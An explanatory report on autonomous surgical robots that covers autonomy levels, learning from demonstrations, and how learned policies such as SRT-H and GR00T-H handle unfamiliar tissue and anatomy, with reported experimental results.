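# Autonomous surgical robots: recognising novel situations and establishing safety before clinical use

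## What an autonomous surgical robot does, and what counts as a novel situation

An autonomous surgical robot performs part of an operation by choosing its own instrument movements. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first robotic surgery to 1985, when the task was taking brain biopsies. The robots in hospitals today still mostly reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands. In the last few years, laboratories have trained robots on recorded demonstrations, and some of these robots have completed steps of an operation on animal tissue with nobody at the controls. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a robot that worked on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. Because patients vary and these robots learn from a limited set of cases, their makers need to know, before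 one operates on a person, whether it can recognise a case unlike those in its training and what it should do then.

### Copying a surgeon's hands, or choosing movements

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from an endoscope (a camera on a thin tube inserted through a small incision) and moves two hand controllers. Motors reproduce those movements with instruments inside the patient. The best-known robot of this type is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Its newest version can let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the hand controllers, but the surgeon still controls the camera and instruments and remains responsible for the procedure (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

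Headlines often fail to distinguish autonomous robots from remotely controlled ones. In July 2026 the University of California San Diego announced that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but the robots made no decisions themselves. Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, explained directly under that headline that human surgeons were steering the robots remotely. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti. Teleoperace obešla limity jemné motoriky*, the surgeon sat a few metres away wearing a headset, and a second clinician assisted at the table.

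In an autonomous robot, a computer replaces the surgeon's hands in this chain. The arms, instruments and camera can stay the same. Many laboratories use the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a programmable research version of the da Vinci whose arms can follow either a person at the console or a computer. In the systems most relevant to this report, the computer runs a policy, which is a learned program that turns camera images and the robot's state into the next movements.

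### The control loop

In *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026), the policy is a function

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, x_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the cameras deliver at time $t$, $x_t$ is the state of the robot's arms, $a_t$ is the next action, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the neural network that training has adjusted.

One pass through the loop starts with the images. The gallbladder recordings in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) give an example of the inputs. Thirty times a second, the team recorded two pictures from the endoscope, one for each eye, and two more from small cameras on the instrument shafts. They also recorded the position of each instrument tip (three coordinates, plus four numbers for its orientation) and the opening angle of its jaws. The policy uses such inputs to compute the next movement or, in many systems,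 a short sequence of movements. According to *SurgVIL* (2026), the Surgical Robot Transformer systems, which include SRT-H, express these as relative actions, meaning shifts from where the instrument is now rather than targets in fixed coordinates. The motors carry out the sequence, the tissue gives way a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Older designs for autonomous machines separate this into stages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a four-stage model: sense, understand, decide, act. A policy that goes straight from images to movements combines understanding and deciding in one network, so there may be no intermediate result, such as "this tube is the duct", for an engineer to check. The network also returns a movement in the same form for every input, including a blurred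 image or one showing an organ absent from its training data.

### Levels of autonomy, and where clinical robots stand

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 to 5, and most of the field now uses some version of them. One way to read the scale is to ask who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. This approach comes from an international technical report on medical equipment, summarised in Nagy and Haidegger's *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022). Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used both the scale and the report to define the levels for surgery. The table follows their definitions and includes their examples where a device exists.

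| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything without a robot | Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot steadies, guides or constrains | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the settings and selects a preprogrammed action; the robot executes it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
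| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans from the patient's data; the surgeon chooses or revises one; the robot executes it | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan and the surgeon approves it; the robot can finish alone but may ask for help | No cleared device. It might plan and perform one stage of a gallbladder removal and call the surgeon if its uncertainty grew too large |
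| 5, full autonomy | The robot makes every decision, including those before the operation, without approval | No cleared device. It would take a gallbladder patient from first scan to closed incision |

Lee and colleagues applied these definitions to every robot they could find in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records with clearances from 2015 to December 2023. Of 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. The three at Level 3 mill bone, guide prostate biopsy needles and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, gives suturing as an example of a Level 3 task, but none of these three robots sutures. FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49, which used it to help with camera control, measurement and lining up the robot with the patient. So almost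 all the autonomy that patients already encounter is programmed rather than learned.

That count is now almost three years old and covers one country, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. A surgeon performed the first commercial US operation with Medtronic's newly cleared Hugo robot (Medtronic, 2026). *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places dental implant robots at Levels 1 and 2, and the Level 2 robots can drill the socket or place the implant by themselves while the dentist supervises. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, still relies on the count by Lee and colleagues and describes AI used during robotic operations as almost entirely preclinical, with only a few experiments in live pigs.

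Some writers rate existing systems higher. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, but he names no Level 4 device. His examples are a laboratory gallbladder experiment and a prostate operation that a surgeon in London performed on a patient in Gibraltar, which is teleoperation and therefore Level 1. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, have a better argument. They put laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the machine alters the tissue in both, and they say that pacemakers work at Level 5 "in all but name". Their disagreement with Lee and colleagues is mostly about definitions, because they consider who or what does the cutting, while Lee and colleagues also consider who made the plan. By Lee and colleagues' definitions, bone milling is Level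 3 because the surgeon can revise the robot's plan, and a laser that follows settings chosen by the surgeon would presumably be Level 2.

A learned policy fits none of these levels well. Level 2 covers preprogrammed, predictable actions, and a policy's movements are neither. Level 3 requires a plan that the surgeon can inspect beforehand, and a policy that reacts to each new image may never produce one. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming "step-level autonomy", which describes how much of the operation the robot did but not how much supervision it would need.

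### Gallbladder removal, the usual test case

Most of the experiments concern one operation, the removal of the gallbladder (cholecystectomy). According to Hansen and colleagues, surgeons in the United States perform over 750,000 a year. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Bile leaves it through the cystic duct, and blood reaches it through the cystic artery. The surgeon has to close both before cutting them, or bile and blood will leak into the abdomen. The surgeon also has to identify them correctly, because the main bile duct runs close by.

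Cholec80, a public collection of 80 videos of real operations, divides the work into seven surgical phases. *Extended KAFR* lists them in this order: preparation, dissection of Calot's triangle (the small area beside the liver where the two tubes run), clipping and cutting, dissection of the gallbladder from the liver, putting the gallbladder in a bag, cleaning and coagulation, and pulling the gallbladder out. The dissection of Calot's triangle ends when both tubes are clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety.

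During clipping and cutting, one instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which separates the tubes. A second instrument places two clips close together at the bottom of the first tube and a third at the top, and scissors then cut the tube. The same happens on the second tube. Hansen and colleagues divide this into 17 tasks: the initial grasp, three clips and a cut for each tube, and a return to the starting position after each clip or cut to reload or change the instrument.

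Kim and colleagues' robot performed only this phase, one of seven. In the recordings used to train it, people had already done the delicate dissection around the tubes. News reports that a robot has "performed a cholecystectomy" usually refer to this much smaller task.

Experiments on the operation take place in three settings. A phantom is an artificial model, such as a silicone organ. Ex vivo means tissue removed from the body, such as the pig gallbladders with attached liver that Hansen and colleagues used. In vivo means a living animal or person, such as the two pigs in San Diego. A cut vessel bleeds as it would in a patient only in vivo, because the heart is beating.

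### Five kinds of novel situation

A novel situation is a state of the patient, the tissue, the instruments or the room that the training data did not cover. Engineers also use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for inputs unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. In surgery it helps to sort novel situations into five kinds, although a case can belong to several.

In the mildest kind of novel situation, the anatomy and the task are as usual but the picture looks different. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the researchers putting red dye on the tissue to imitate blood. Nothing in the training data looked like this.

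Unusual anatomy changes the correct movements as well as the image. In some pigs the cystic artery crosses the duct or splits into branches. Hansen and colleagues excluded such tissue, about 10% of the total, and kept only gallbladders with two separable tubes. Their recordings therefore include no examples of an artery in the way of the duct for a policy to learn from, and a rule such as "clip the left tube, then the right one" may make no sense in that situation.

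Unexpected events can also make a familiar scene unfamiliar partway through an operation. During the second of the San Diego operations, some bile leaked and the liver bed bled. The team used suction and sealed the tissue with an electric current. If a policy is trained only on clipping and cutting, its training data contains no demonstration of either response.

The fourth kind is a sensor or actuator fault, which makes the situation novel even though the patient is ordinary. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images and degrading sensor mounts among the causes. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* relays a recent example from a company founder's own account, not peer reviewed, of an experiment on a live mouse. An AI model was controlling a motorised injection rig, and someone moved the rig by hand during a pause, so the controller no longer had the needle's true position.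 It then calculated a target at 34 mm on an axis with a range of 30 mm, and a safety check blocked the move. This was partly luck, because a range check alone would have allowed the move if the same error had produced a target at 25 mm.

Finally, someone may give the robot a task outside its training. A policy trained to clip and cut has no demonstrations of peeling the gallbladder off the liver, even though this is the next step in the same operation, on the same organ and with the same camera view.

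How much of this the robot has to handle depends on what its makers claim for it. Hodge and colleagues use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, outside which no safety guarantee holds. If the makers restrict a gallbladder robot to patients with two separable tubes, a crossing artery lies outside the domain, and the robot must notice it and stop. If they offer the robot for all patients, the same artery lies inside the domain and is a gap in the training data. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, argues that every automated function should declare its operating domain, failure modes and plan for handing over control.

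### Novelty is not the same as failure

A robot can succeed in a new situation. SRT-H still performed well in the red-dye video, and Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it also did so when the researchers changed its starting position. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since dye changes the colour of the tissue but does not well up from a cut vessel as blood does.

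A robot can also make errors in a familiar situation. Other videos on the same page show SRT-H missing the gallbladder with its grasper, overshooting with the clip applier, and aiming a clip at both tubes at once, all in tasks it had trained on. Each time, the part of the policy that issues instructions corrected the movement and the robot carried on. A rollout (one attempt at the task from start to finish) could therefore still succeed despite these errors. The training data already included some of these kinds of error, because the team had deliberately recorded demonstrations of recovering from missed grasps and misaligned grippers.

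Hodge and colleagues describe how a model can have gaps within the range of situations it was supposed to have learned, as well as where training data is thin. Their example is a traffic-sign detector that never learned one particular sign because its developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. The surgical equivalent would be a gallbladder that the policy handles badly even though it resembles dozens in the training set and nothing in the image looks unusual enough to give a warning.

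A monitor that raises an alarm based only on how unfamiliar the image looks would probably stop the robot at the red dye, where it needed no help, and fail to detect the missed grasp. One that checks only for failing movements can miss the crossing artery until the robot has begun to do the wrong thing, when the scissors may already have closed.

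## How a robot learns a surgical procedure from demonstrations

Most of the robots in these experiments learned by imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the movements in expert demonstrations, without hand-written rules for steps such as where to place a clip. An expert steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements from similar images. The method has worked well on some animal tissue, but the recordings give the policy little guidance once an attempt departs from them.

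### From recordings to a policy

For the gallbladder recordings, Hansen and colleagues had a data collector sit at the console of a dVRK and wear a headset that showed the tissue in three dimensions. The team added a centre line and two boxes to this view so that the tubes and instruments would start in about the same place each time. A foot pedal started and stopped the recording, so each file contained a single task, such as placing the first clip, and needed no further labelling.

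The team wanted thousands of demonstrations from 34 gallbladders, but a person can cut a tube only once. The collectors therefore repeated each task many times on the same gallbladder, using clips whose latches no longer worked and stopping the scissors before the jaws closed. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition, so most of the cutting demonstrations contain no actual cut. Afterwards the team edited the recorded jaw angles so that the scissors appeared to close fully.

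At each instant $t$ a recording supplies the images $o_t$, the state of the arms $x_t$ and the movement $a_t$ that the person made. During training, the network computes its own movement from the same $o_t$ and $x_t$, and the computer measures how far the two movements differ. The average difference is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In a simple form it is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t, x_t) - a_t \rVert$$

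where $N$ is the number of recorded instants. After each batch of examples the computer shifts the numbers in $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and it repeats this thousands of times.

Many surgical policies predict a chunk, meaning the next $k$ movements at once, and training compares all $k$ with what the person did:

$$\pi_\theta(o_t, x_t) = (\hat a_t, \hat a_{t+1}, \dots, \hat a_{t+k-1})$$

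The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), introduced in 2023, predicts movements in short sequences, called chunks, and has become a common baseline in surgical robotics. Chunks help partly because people hesitate during demonstrations. If a demonstrator paused above the tissue, a policy that predicts one movement at a time may learn to stay still there, and it then remains stuck because the camera image doesn't change. A chunk that includes both the pause and the movement after it keeps the robot from getting stuck.

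Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, call the loss on held-out demonstrations a poor guide to success on the real task. The held-out images all come from runs that a person was steering, but in a rollout the policy's own earlier movements determine which image comes next.

### How small errors grow

Suppose that a policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a wrong movement at each step while it is in familiar territory. Suppose also that after one wrong movement it is somewhere no demonstration covers, and stays wrong until the end. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

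$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and 600 steps, which is 20 seconds of movement at 30 steps a second, a policy that never recovers from a mistake would take about 180 wrong steps by this estimate. The estimate overcounts a little, and the exact answer is about 149. If the policy could return to situations covered by the demonstrations straight after each mistake, the same error rate would give an expected $\varepsilon T$, or 0.6, wrong steps.

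This is close to a worst case, because real policies often drift back by themselves, but the problem could still arise in surgery. For example, a gripper might close a few millimetres to one side of the gallbladder. The image would then show a closed gripper next to the tissue, and the most similar images in a set of perfect demonstrations may be those in which the gripper has closed on the gallbladder and the next movement is to pull. The robot could therefore pull without holding the gallbladder.

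The standard remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to collect demonstrations from the states that the policy itself reaches. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a version used on a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. The researchers ran the current policy, and whenever it began to fail, an operator took over and steered the arms back to a position from which the task could continue. They threw away the failing movements, added the corrections to the original demonstrations and trained the same network further.

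Chunks also reduce the problem, because 600 steps in chunks of 30 require only 20 decisions. However, the robot carries out each chunk without using any newer image. This matters little for a gallbladder held still in a rack, but in a patient who is breathing, tissue can move during the chunk.

### Planning by hand, and learning by trial and error

Earlier autonomous robots needed no demonstrations. They mostly relied on pre-programmed actions, according to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025). The best-known is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sewed together the ends of a pig's intestine in 2022. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how STAR worked. Markers on the tissue glowed in near-infrared light, and a special endoscope combined this signal with a three-dimensional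 scan. Planning software used the combined data to compute where the stitches should go, and a state machine hand-written by engineers moved the robot from one stage to the next.

An engineer can inspect such a plan before the needle moves and trace a wrong stitch to a wrong measurement or rule. These checks are valuable for safety, and a network like SRT-H doesn't allow them. But such a plan requires someone to foresee every stage and transition. The Robot Report describes STAR as dependent on marked tissue, a tightly controlled setting and a fixed plan, whereas SRT-H worked from ordinary colour images.

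Reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations with practice. The designers write a reward, a number $r_t$ that is high when the robot makes progress, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The policy trains in states that its own movements produce, so its training includes the situations its mistakes lead to. Because it makes a great many mistakes, this training has to take place in a simulator.

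Yonghao Long, Qi Dou and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong took this route in 2025. According to CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation*, one part of their system finds the relevant objects in the endoscope image, and another converts them into physical quantities of the kind a simulator provides. The policy uses these quantities to choose a movement, and a conventional controller uses the camera to guide the instrument precisely. Because the policy works with physical quantities instead of raw images, the team could train it in simulation and run it on a real robot without retraining.

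CUHK announced that the robot had pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. That is a harder setting than a gallbladder on a bench, though the three tasks are short and separate. The demonstration shows that a skill learned in simulation can work in a living body, but the announcement does not include the number of attempts or the success rate.

### SRT-H: instructions above, movements below

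Kim and colleagues' Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) splits the policy into two networks, both trained by imitation. The high-level policy generates instructions in ordinary language, and the low-level policy moves the arms.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy processes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds. It produces a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a correction flag. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and the two wrist cameras to compute a chunk of about two seconds of movement. The robot carries out roughly 30 time steps of the chunk when grasping and 20 when clipping or cutting,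 and then the low-level policy computes a new one.

Kim and colleagues trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. Hansen and colleagues, who published the recordings, count 13,188 normal demonstrations and about 5,155 recovery demonstrations. The recovery demonstrations start from deliberately bad positions. They have the same purpose as DAgger, but a person guesses in advance which mistakes the policy will make.

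Normal demonstrations and recoveries were stored in separate folders, and the folder determined the flag, which was false for every normal demonstration and true for every recovery. The flag therefore separates images like those in one folder from images like those in the other. It is not a general detector of trouble, because neither folder includes problems such as a bleeding vessel.

The team did add some learning from the policy's own rollouts. A person could correct the robot in words as it worked, and the researchers used these corrections to train the high-level policy further. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), an earlier project on household-style tasks, indicates why this step matters. Its high-level policy had corrections in its training data from the start, but rarely issued one until the researchers trained it further on people's spoken feedback.

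SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight unfamiliar gallbladders and corrected its own mistakes. Nobody steered it, but people loaded new clips and changed the instruments whenever it paused for them. Eight successes out of eight are a striking result for a learned policy, but the underlying failure rate could still be substantial.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time, the flag 95% of the time and the correction, out of 18 options, 70% of the time. A robot can finish every operation even though 30% of the corrections are wrong, because most wrong corrections are small shifts in open space and a new instruction follows three seconds later.

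To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kim and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component and measure what changes. They tested four reduced versions: one without corrective instructions, one without wrist cameras, one without the extra training on spoken corrections, and one that went straight from images to movements with no language level. They compared success rate, duration and the ability to recover from bad positions. In the published abstract, they report that the two-level design improved recovery.

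The wrist-camera test matters in practice because the cameras are too bulky for the ports through which instruments enter a patient, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. A clinical version of the robot would need smaller cameras or have to work without them.

*SutureBot* (2025) suggests that choosing the next step is easier than carrying it out. It used a similar two-level design for stitching, with ten complete attempts per policy. When a human operator replaced the high-level policy and gave the instructions, the results stayed about the same, so the failures came mostly from the movements. Stitching always follows the same order, though, so this is weak evidence about operations in which the surgeon has to decide what to do next.

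### Pooling recordings from many robots

SRT-H learned one phase of one operation on one model of robot from about 20 hours of recordings. Repeating this process for every operation and every robot would be slow. In other areas of AI, developers first train a large network on varied data (pretraining), then adjust it to a specific task with a small amount of data (fine-tuning). This approach might work for surgery if recordings from many hospitals and laboratories can serve as the varied data.

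Nelson and colleagues report that several large models, pretrained mostly on data from robots handling everyday objects, were clearly worse at stitching than a small ACT policy trained only on stitching demonstrations. They attribute this to the mismatch between the two settings, because surgical tissue deforms, the endoscope gives an unusual view, and many surgical actions are irreversible.

Their answer is Open-H-Embodiment, a collection of 780 hours of video with matching instrument movements from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. The largest earlier public surgical dataset from a single robot was the 20 hours of gallbladder recordings. Almost two thirds of the new collection, 499 hours, comes from operations on patients in which surgeons controlled the robot. Ex vivo tissue supplies 75 hours and live animals only three. (Ordinary surgical videos are far more plentiful but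 contain no recorded movements, and *SurgVIL* tries to make use of them anyway.)

The team used this collection to build GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They started from GR00T-N1.6, a general robot model made by the chip company NVIDIA, and trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical recordings. The company CMR Surgical had supplied 489 hours of the whole collection, so the team limited the company's data to 20% of the training steps. As in SRT-H, they used relative actions, which make recordings from differently built arms comparable. They also gave each robot configuration its own final layer in the network, because the cables that drive the instruments stretch and wear differently from machine to machine. To use the model on a particular robot, a laboratory fine-tunes only the parts that produce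 movements.

The main test was stitching on a silicone pad. Each attempt had five stages (picking up the needle, passing it across, pushing it through, pulling it out and tying the knot) and ended at the first failure. GR00T-H completed the first two stages in all 20 attempts, the third in 12, and the whole task in five. GR00T-N1.6 and ACT each completed the third stage in four attempts, and a fourth model, LingBot-VA, did so in one. None of these three models completed the whole task.

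The five successes in 20 attempts are the first complete ones on this test in the comparison, but the policy still failed 75% of the time on silicone. ACT did worse than in its original publication, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to worn instruments and replacement cameras. They take this as a sign that pretraining makes a policy less sensitive to gradual hardware changes. This is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that effect.

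Pretraining also reduced the amount of new data needed. With about two hours of stitching demonstrations, GR00T-H completed 47% of individual stages, the same as ACT. With six hours, in ten trials per stage, it completed 73%, compared with 50% for ACT and 37% for GR00T-N1.6. With different lighting and a wound layout absent from training, GR00T-H averaged 54%, GR00T-N1.6 30% and ACT 5%. The paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number of trials per stage in that test.

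On pork belly, the team divided a complete stitch into 29 small tasks and tried each one ten times. GR00T-H succeeded in 64% of the attempts. The team tested the tasks separately, so this figure is not the chance of completing a stitch. The robot picked up the needle in all ten attempts, but it cut the thread in only two of ten attempts at one cutting task and three of ten at the other. If those outcomes are independent, the chance of making both cuts in one run is 6%, even if the other 27 tasks go perfectly. The team suggests collecting more demonstrations of the weakest tasks. *HumynexSurg-1* (2026), a dataset of liposuction recordings, already cites a successor called GR00T-H-N1.7.

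### What would count as expertise

Imitation learning starts from expert demonstrations, so it matters who the expert was. For the gallbladder recordings, Hansen and colleagues used two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident. One of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so SRT-H mostly reproduces the hand movements of one practised person who isn't a surgeon.

That may be enough for dexterity, the most visible part of surgical skill. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but took about 41% longer. The comparison tested movement rather than the finished result, because the researchers had altered the instruments so that they did not clip or cut. This allowed the surgeon and the robot to use the same tissue.

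The usual definitions of success are similar. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for gallbladder surgery in generated video, counts the first clip as a success if the applier surrounds the left tube, the clip stays on and the arms return to their places. A cut succeeds if the scissors close between the second and third clips. These criteria are clear enough that two people could apply them and agree, but they don't test whether the left tube is the correct one to clip.

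*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* defines skill more broadly, dividing expertise into understanding the scene, attending to the right part of it and selecting an action. Its robot controlled the camera throughout complete operations on soft tissue in vivo, and the surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Controlling the camera well requires following the operation from start to finish, but aiming it badly does far less harm than misdirecting surgical scissors.

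A second part of expertise is recovering from errors, which SRT-H did repeatedly on unfamiliar gallbladders. These errors were of the kind it had trained to correct, in which an instrument is in the wrong place.

Surgeons also know when to stop. A surgeon who can't tell the two tubes apart may call a colleague, switch to open surgery or leave part of the gallbladder behind. None of these experiments tested whether a robot could make that judgement, and a robot couldn't learn it from the recordings. Hansen and colleagues excluded gallbladders with unusual anatomy and checked that every demonstration showed a complete and correct task, so none ends with the operator deciding to stop.

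SRT-H's high-level policy can select a task or a corrective movement, and it can pause for a new clip or instrument, but Kim and colleagues describe no instruction for abandoning the attempt. According to Nelson and colleagues, GR00T-H cannot detect or respond to torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. When robots running learned policies have stopped, something other than the policy has usually stopped them. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a policy removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, and in the fourth a limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before the policy could act.

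### Errors that nobody can undo

Kim and colleagues argue that no learned robot will be free of mistakes, and that it makes more sense to build systems that recover from small, non-critical ones than to try to eliminate every error. A simple calculation for a long procedure supports this. If each of the 17 tasks succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of completing them all at the first attempt is about 17%. If the robot notices each failure and can retry twice, each task succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole sequence 98% of the time. To match that without retries, every task would have to succeed 99.9% of the time at the first attempt, which is far beyond what current policies achieve on most tissue.

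Some tasks, however, allow no second attempt. A robot that misses the gallbladder with its gripper can open it and try again, but if the scissors cut the main bile duct, the patient may need major repair surgery. If the two cuts in the same example have to succeed on the first attempt, the chance of completing the sequence drops from 98% to about 80%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from those two cuts, so more recovery demonstrations for the other 15 tasks would hardly reduce it.

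Kim and colleagues already concede part of the point by writing "small, non-critical mistakes". The remaining disagreement is whether the robot can tell a critical mistake from a harmless one before it acts. It did something close to this in one of their videos, when the high-level policy redirected a clip applier that was aiming at both tubes. But the high-level policy issues a new instruction only every three seconds. If the time steps match the 30 images a second in the recordings, a chunk of cutting actions lasts about two thirds of a second, so the scissors could close between instructions.

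Kim and colleagues also want people to be able to step in easily, for example by speaking to the robot. A spoken correction works well for a gripper drifting left, but it is probably too slow for scissors that are already closing, unless the robot waits for approval before each cut. ZME Science reports that the team plans to add estimates of the robot's uncertainty, which could prompt it to pause before closing the scissors.

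## Where learned skill fails on unfamiliar tissue and anatomy

A policy that is reliable on the material it trained on can fail almost every time on real tissue. In *SurgVIL*, a preprint from August 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and NVIDIA recorded 500 demonstrations of picking up a surgical needle from a practice pad and trained an ACT policy on them. With the same robot and task throughout, the policy lifted the needle in 17 of 20 trials on the pad, but in only one of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder and one of 20 on chicken breast with artificial blood.

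### More practice on the pad, or videos of real operations

While recording the training demonstrations, the team often moved the pad and the needle, changed the lighting and started the instrument from different positions, but the needle always lay on the pad. When the team doubled the demonstrations to 1,000, the policy succeeded 19 times on the pad, never on pig tissue and once on chicken.

The team repeated the comparison with two pretrained models, GR00T-H and a general robot model called π0. Across all three models, successes on tissue fell from 17 to 10 in 120 trials when the phantom data was doubled. The team suggests that extra phantom data may make a policy more specific to the phantom. The drop is small enough that it could be chance, but the results give no evidence that more recordings of the same kind would help.

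They then added 500 clips of needle pick-ups, mostly from public collections of da Vinci videos. Such videos lack recorded movements, so the team estimated them. Their software draws a computer model of the instrument, compares the drawing with a video frame, and adjusts the model's position and angle until the two match. The model's shift from one frame to the next is the estimated movement. On images with known positions, the estimates were off by 6.3 mm on average for the needle driver and 9.5 mm for the scissors used in a later task. These rough estimates can still be useful because the policy learns relative movements, and an error that stays the same from frame to frame cancels out.

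Each training step used equal numbers of phantom and video examples, but errors on the videos counted half as much:

$$L = L_{\text{phantom}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{video}}$$

The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials for ACT and GR00T-H.

| Policy | Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken with artificial blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 500 phantom | 17 | 1 | 1 |
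| ACT | 1,000 phantom | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| ACT | 500 phantom, 500 video | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 500 phantom | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 1,000 phantom | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | 500 phantom, 500 video | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The videos helped ACT most on pig tissue, which looked similar to the scenes in the videos. On chicken, which did not, the policy still failed in 16 of 20 trials. So the videos seem to have prepared the policy for one more kind of background, but to have done much less to make it work regardless of background.

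With phantom demonstrations alone, GR00T-H, which had surgical pretraining, succeeded eight times on pig tissue, while ACT succeeded once. GR00T-H's result was close to ACT's with the videos added. Adding the videos to GR00T-H gave only two more successes on pig tissue, too few to distinguish from chance. π0, whose pretraining was not surgical, went from two successes to five when the videos were added.

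To check whether the estimated movements mattered, the team trained the models on the same videos with every movement set to zero. Across both kinds of tissue and all three models, the success rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points with the estimated movements. The team concludes that seeing varied tissue is not enough alone. However, the comparison put the zero-movement models at a disadvantage, because the movements are relative and zero means staying still. These models therefore trained on 500 examples of doing nothing above real tissue.

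Part of the difficulty was finding the needle. When a separate network located the needle in the first image and passed its position and direction to the policy, ACT with videos improved to 13 successes on pig tissue and eight on chicken. GR00T-H with the same additions did best, with 14 successes on pig tissue and nine on chicken, but it still failed more than half the time on chicken.

### Duct and artery in unusual places

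In the other task, the robot had to cut a tube that already carried three clips, without damaging anything nearby. The team recorded 700 demonstrations on a gallbladder phantom and added 700 video clips from ImitateCholec, the recordings that Kim and colleagues used to train SRT-H, again with estimated movements. They tested the policies on the phantom and on two kinds of ex vivo tissue. In the normal tissue, the cystic duct was on the left of the image, as in the videos. In the abnormal tissue, the duct and artery were either on opposite sides from normal or not fully dissected. The table again shows the number of successes in 20 trials.

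| Policy | Training data | Phantom | Normal tissue | Switched or not fully dissected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 700 phantom | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | 700 phantom, 700 video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| GR00T-H | 700 phantom | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | 700 phantom, 700 video | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| π0 | 700 phantom | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | 700 phantom, 700 video | 13 | 7 | 4 |

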